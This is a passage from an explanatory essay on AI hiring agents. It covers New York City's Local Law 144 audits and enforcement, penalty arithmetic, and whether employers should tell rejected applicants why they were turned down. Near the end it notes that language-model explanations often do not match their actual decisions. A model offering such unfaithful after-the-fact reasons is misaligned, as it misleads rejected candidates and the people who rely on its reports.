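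A win for the plaintiffs would help the payroll officer more than the wages clerk. The payroll officer's profile contains a wrong fact, and the request for permission would alert her to it. The clerk's file is accurate, but the agent misjudged it, and it is much less clear that a right to dispute inaccurate information covers a bad judgement.

The money could still change vendors' behaviour. The act provides for $100 to $1,000 per wilful violation, according to National Law Review. If each of the 420 payroll rejections counted as a wilful violation, the total for that single vacancy would be $42,000 to $420,000.

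### New York City's law on audits and notice

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers that use an automated employment decision tool must have it independently audited for bias every year, publish the results and notify candidates. The law does not require employers to tell candidates why the tool rejected them or to offer a human review.

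New York City's law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI (Fisher Phillips, *Are You Compliant with NYC’s New Rules for Using AI*, 2023), but only if it substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion. The city's rules define this as relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that says it treats the agent's score as one of several equally weighted factors can conclude that the law does not apply. Simple knock-out rules also fall outside the definition.

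The rules define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific job, so the payroll officer and everyone else in the sourcing search would get no notice. The bias audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so in the payroll example it would pick up the gap between men and women but miss the larger one between older and younger applicants.

Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been poor. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection covering July 2023 to June 2025, which called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the department had found one (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)).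 The department's checks therefore missed most of the possible breaches the auditors found. One company may account for several of these, so the figures can't be used to work out what share of the city's employers ignore the law.

The auditors also found that complaints had gone to the wrong place. This is a particular problem for a law about notice, because applicants who never got a notice may not know they have anything to complain about. The department has agreed to carry out most of the audit's 13 recommendations. Mills reports penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day counts separately, so 30 days of unlawful use could cost up to $44,000, though an employer that expects nobody to check may still take the risk.

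### What employers say against giving reasons

Employers can reasonably object that they cannot write to everyone. At five minutes a letter, writing to the 420 rejected payroll candidates would take 35 hours, nearly all the time the agent saved.

But the agent's log already contains most of the information the letter needs, so a program can fill it in at almost no cost. The employer could tell the wages clerk that software rejected the application because it found no job with the title "payroll administrator", that it read only the CV and the form, and that a recruiter will look again if the clerk replies within a week.

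Having a person review the replies takes longer. If one in ten rejected applicants replies, the recruiter has 42 files to read, which takes three and a half hours. If half reply, it takes 17 and a half hours. Replies could become very common if applicants' software contests every rejection automatically. An employer could reasonably ask each applicant to name the fact the agent missed, and handle replies about the same criterion together.

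The replies are also useful to the employer. If each of the 40 people who failed the reworded payroll requirement independently has a one in ten chance of replying, there is a 98.5% chance that at least one will. That reply can lead the recruiter to the rest.

A better objection to disclosure is that applicants will game the agent. If an employer reveals that its agent looks for the word "teamwork", applicants will soon add it to their CVs. People who apply for hundreds of jobs could also collect the reasons for their rejections and work out how to get past a popular agent. Disclosing exact scores and thresholds makes this easier.

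Some criteria are easier to game than others once applicants know them. An employer can safely tell people that they need a forklift licence, because it can ask to see the licence. A vague standard is easier to game, but applicants already use AI to tailor their CVs to job descriptions, so secrecy offers limited protection. The employer can tell each person which criterion they failed and what evidence the agent relied on, while keeping the weights and pass mark private. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does not require the employer to publish a formula. A rejected wages clerk might change the job title on their next CV, but a reference from the old employer would show what the work involved.

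An agent records the criterion and the evidence for each rejection anyway, whereas a recruiter who had to explain each one would have far less time to read applications. That is a reason to expect more explanation from the agent, even though employers can correctly say that human recruiters rarely gave reasons either, and many applicants never got a reply.

Software makes it easy to send candidates reasons for a rejection, but those reasons may be false, because language models' explanations often do not match their decisions. A false reason misleads the candidate in a way that a recruiter's silence does not. The employer should therefore send what the systems recorded, such as the requirement as the agent applied it and the documents it opened, and leave out any explanation the model wrote afterwards. If the rejection depended on whether the agent judged the candidate a "strong communicator",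 those records may not show the real reason, and the employer should say so and offer a human review.
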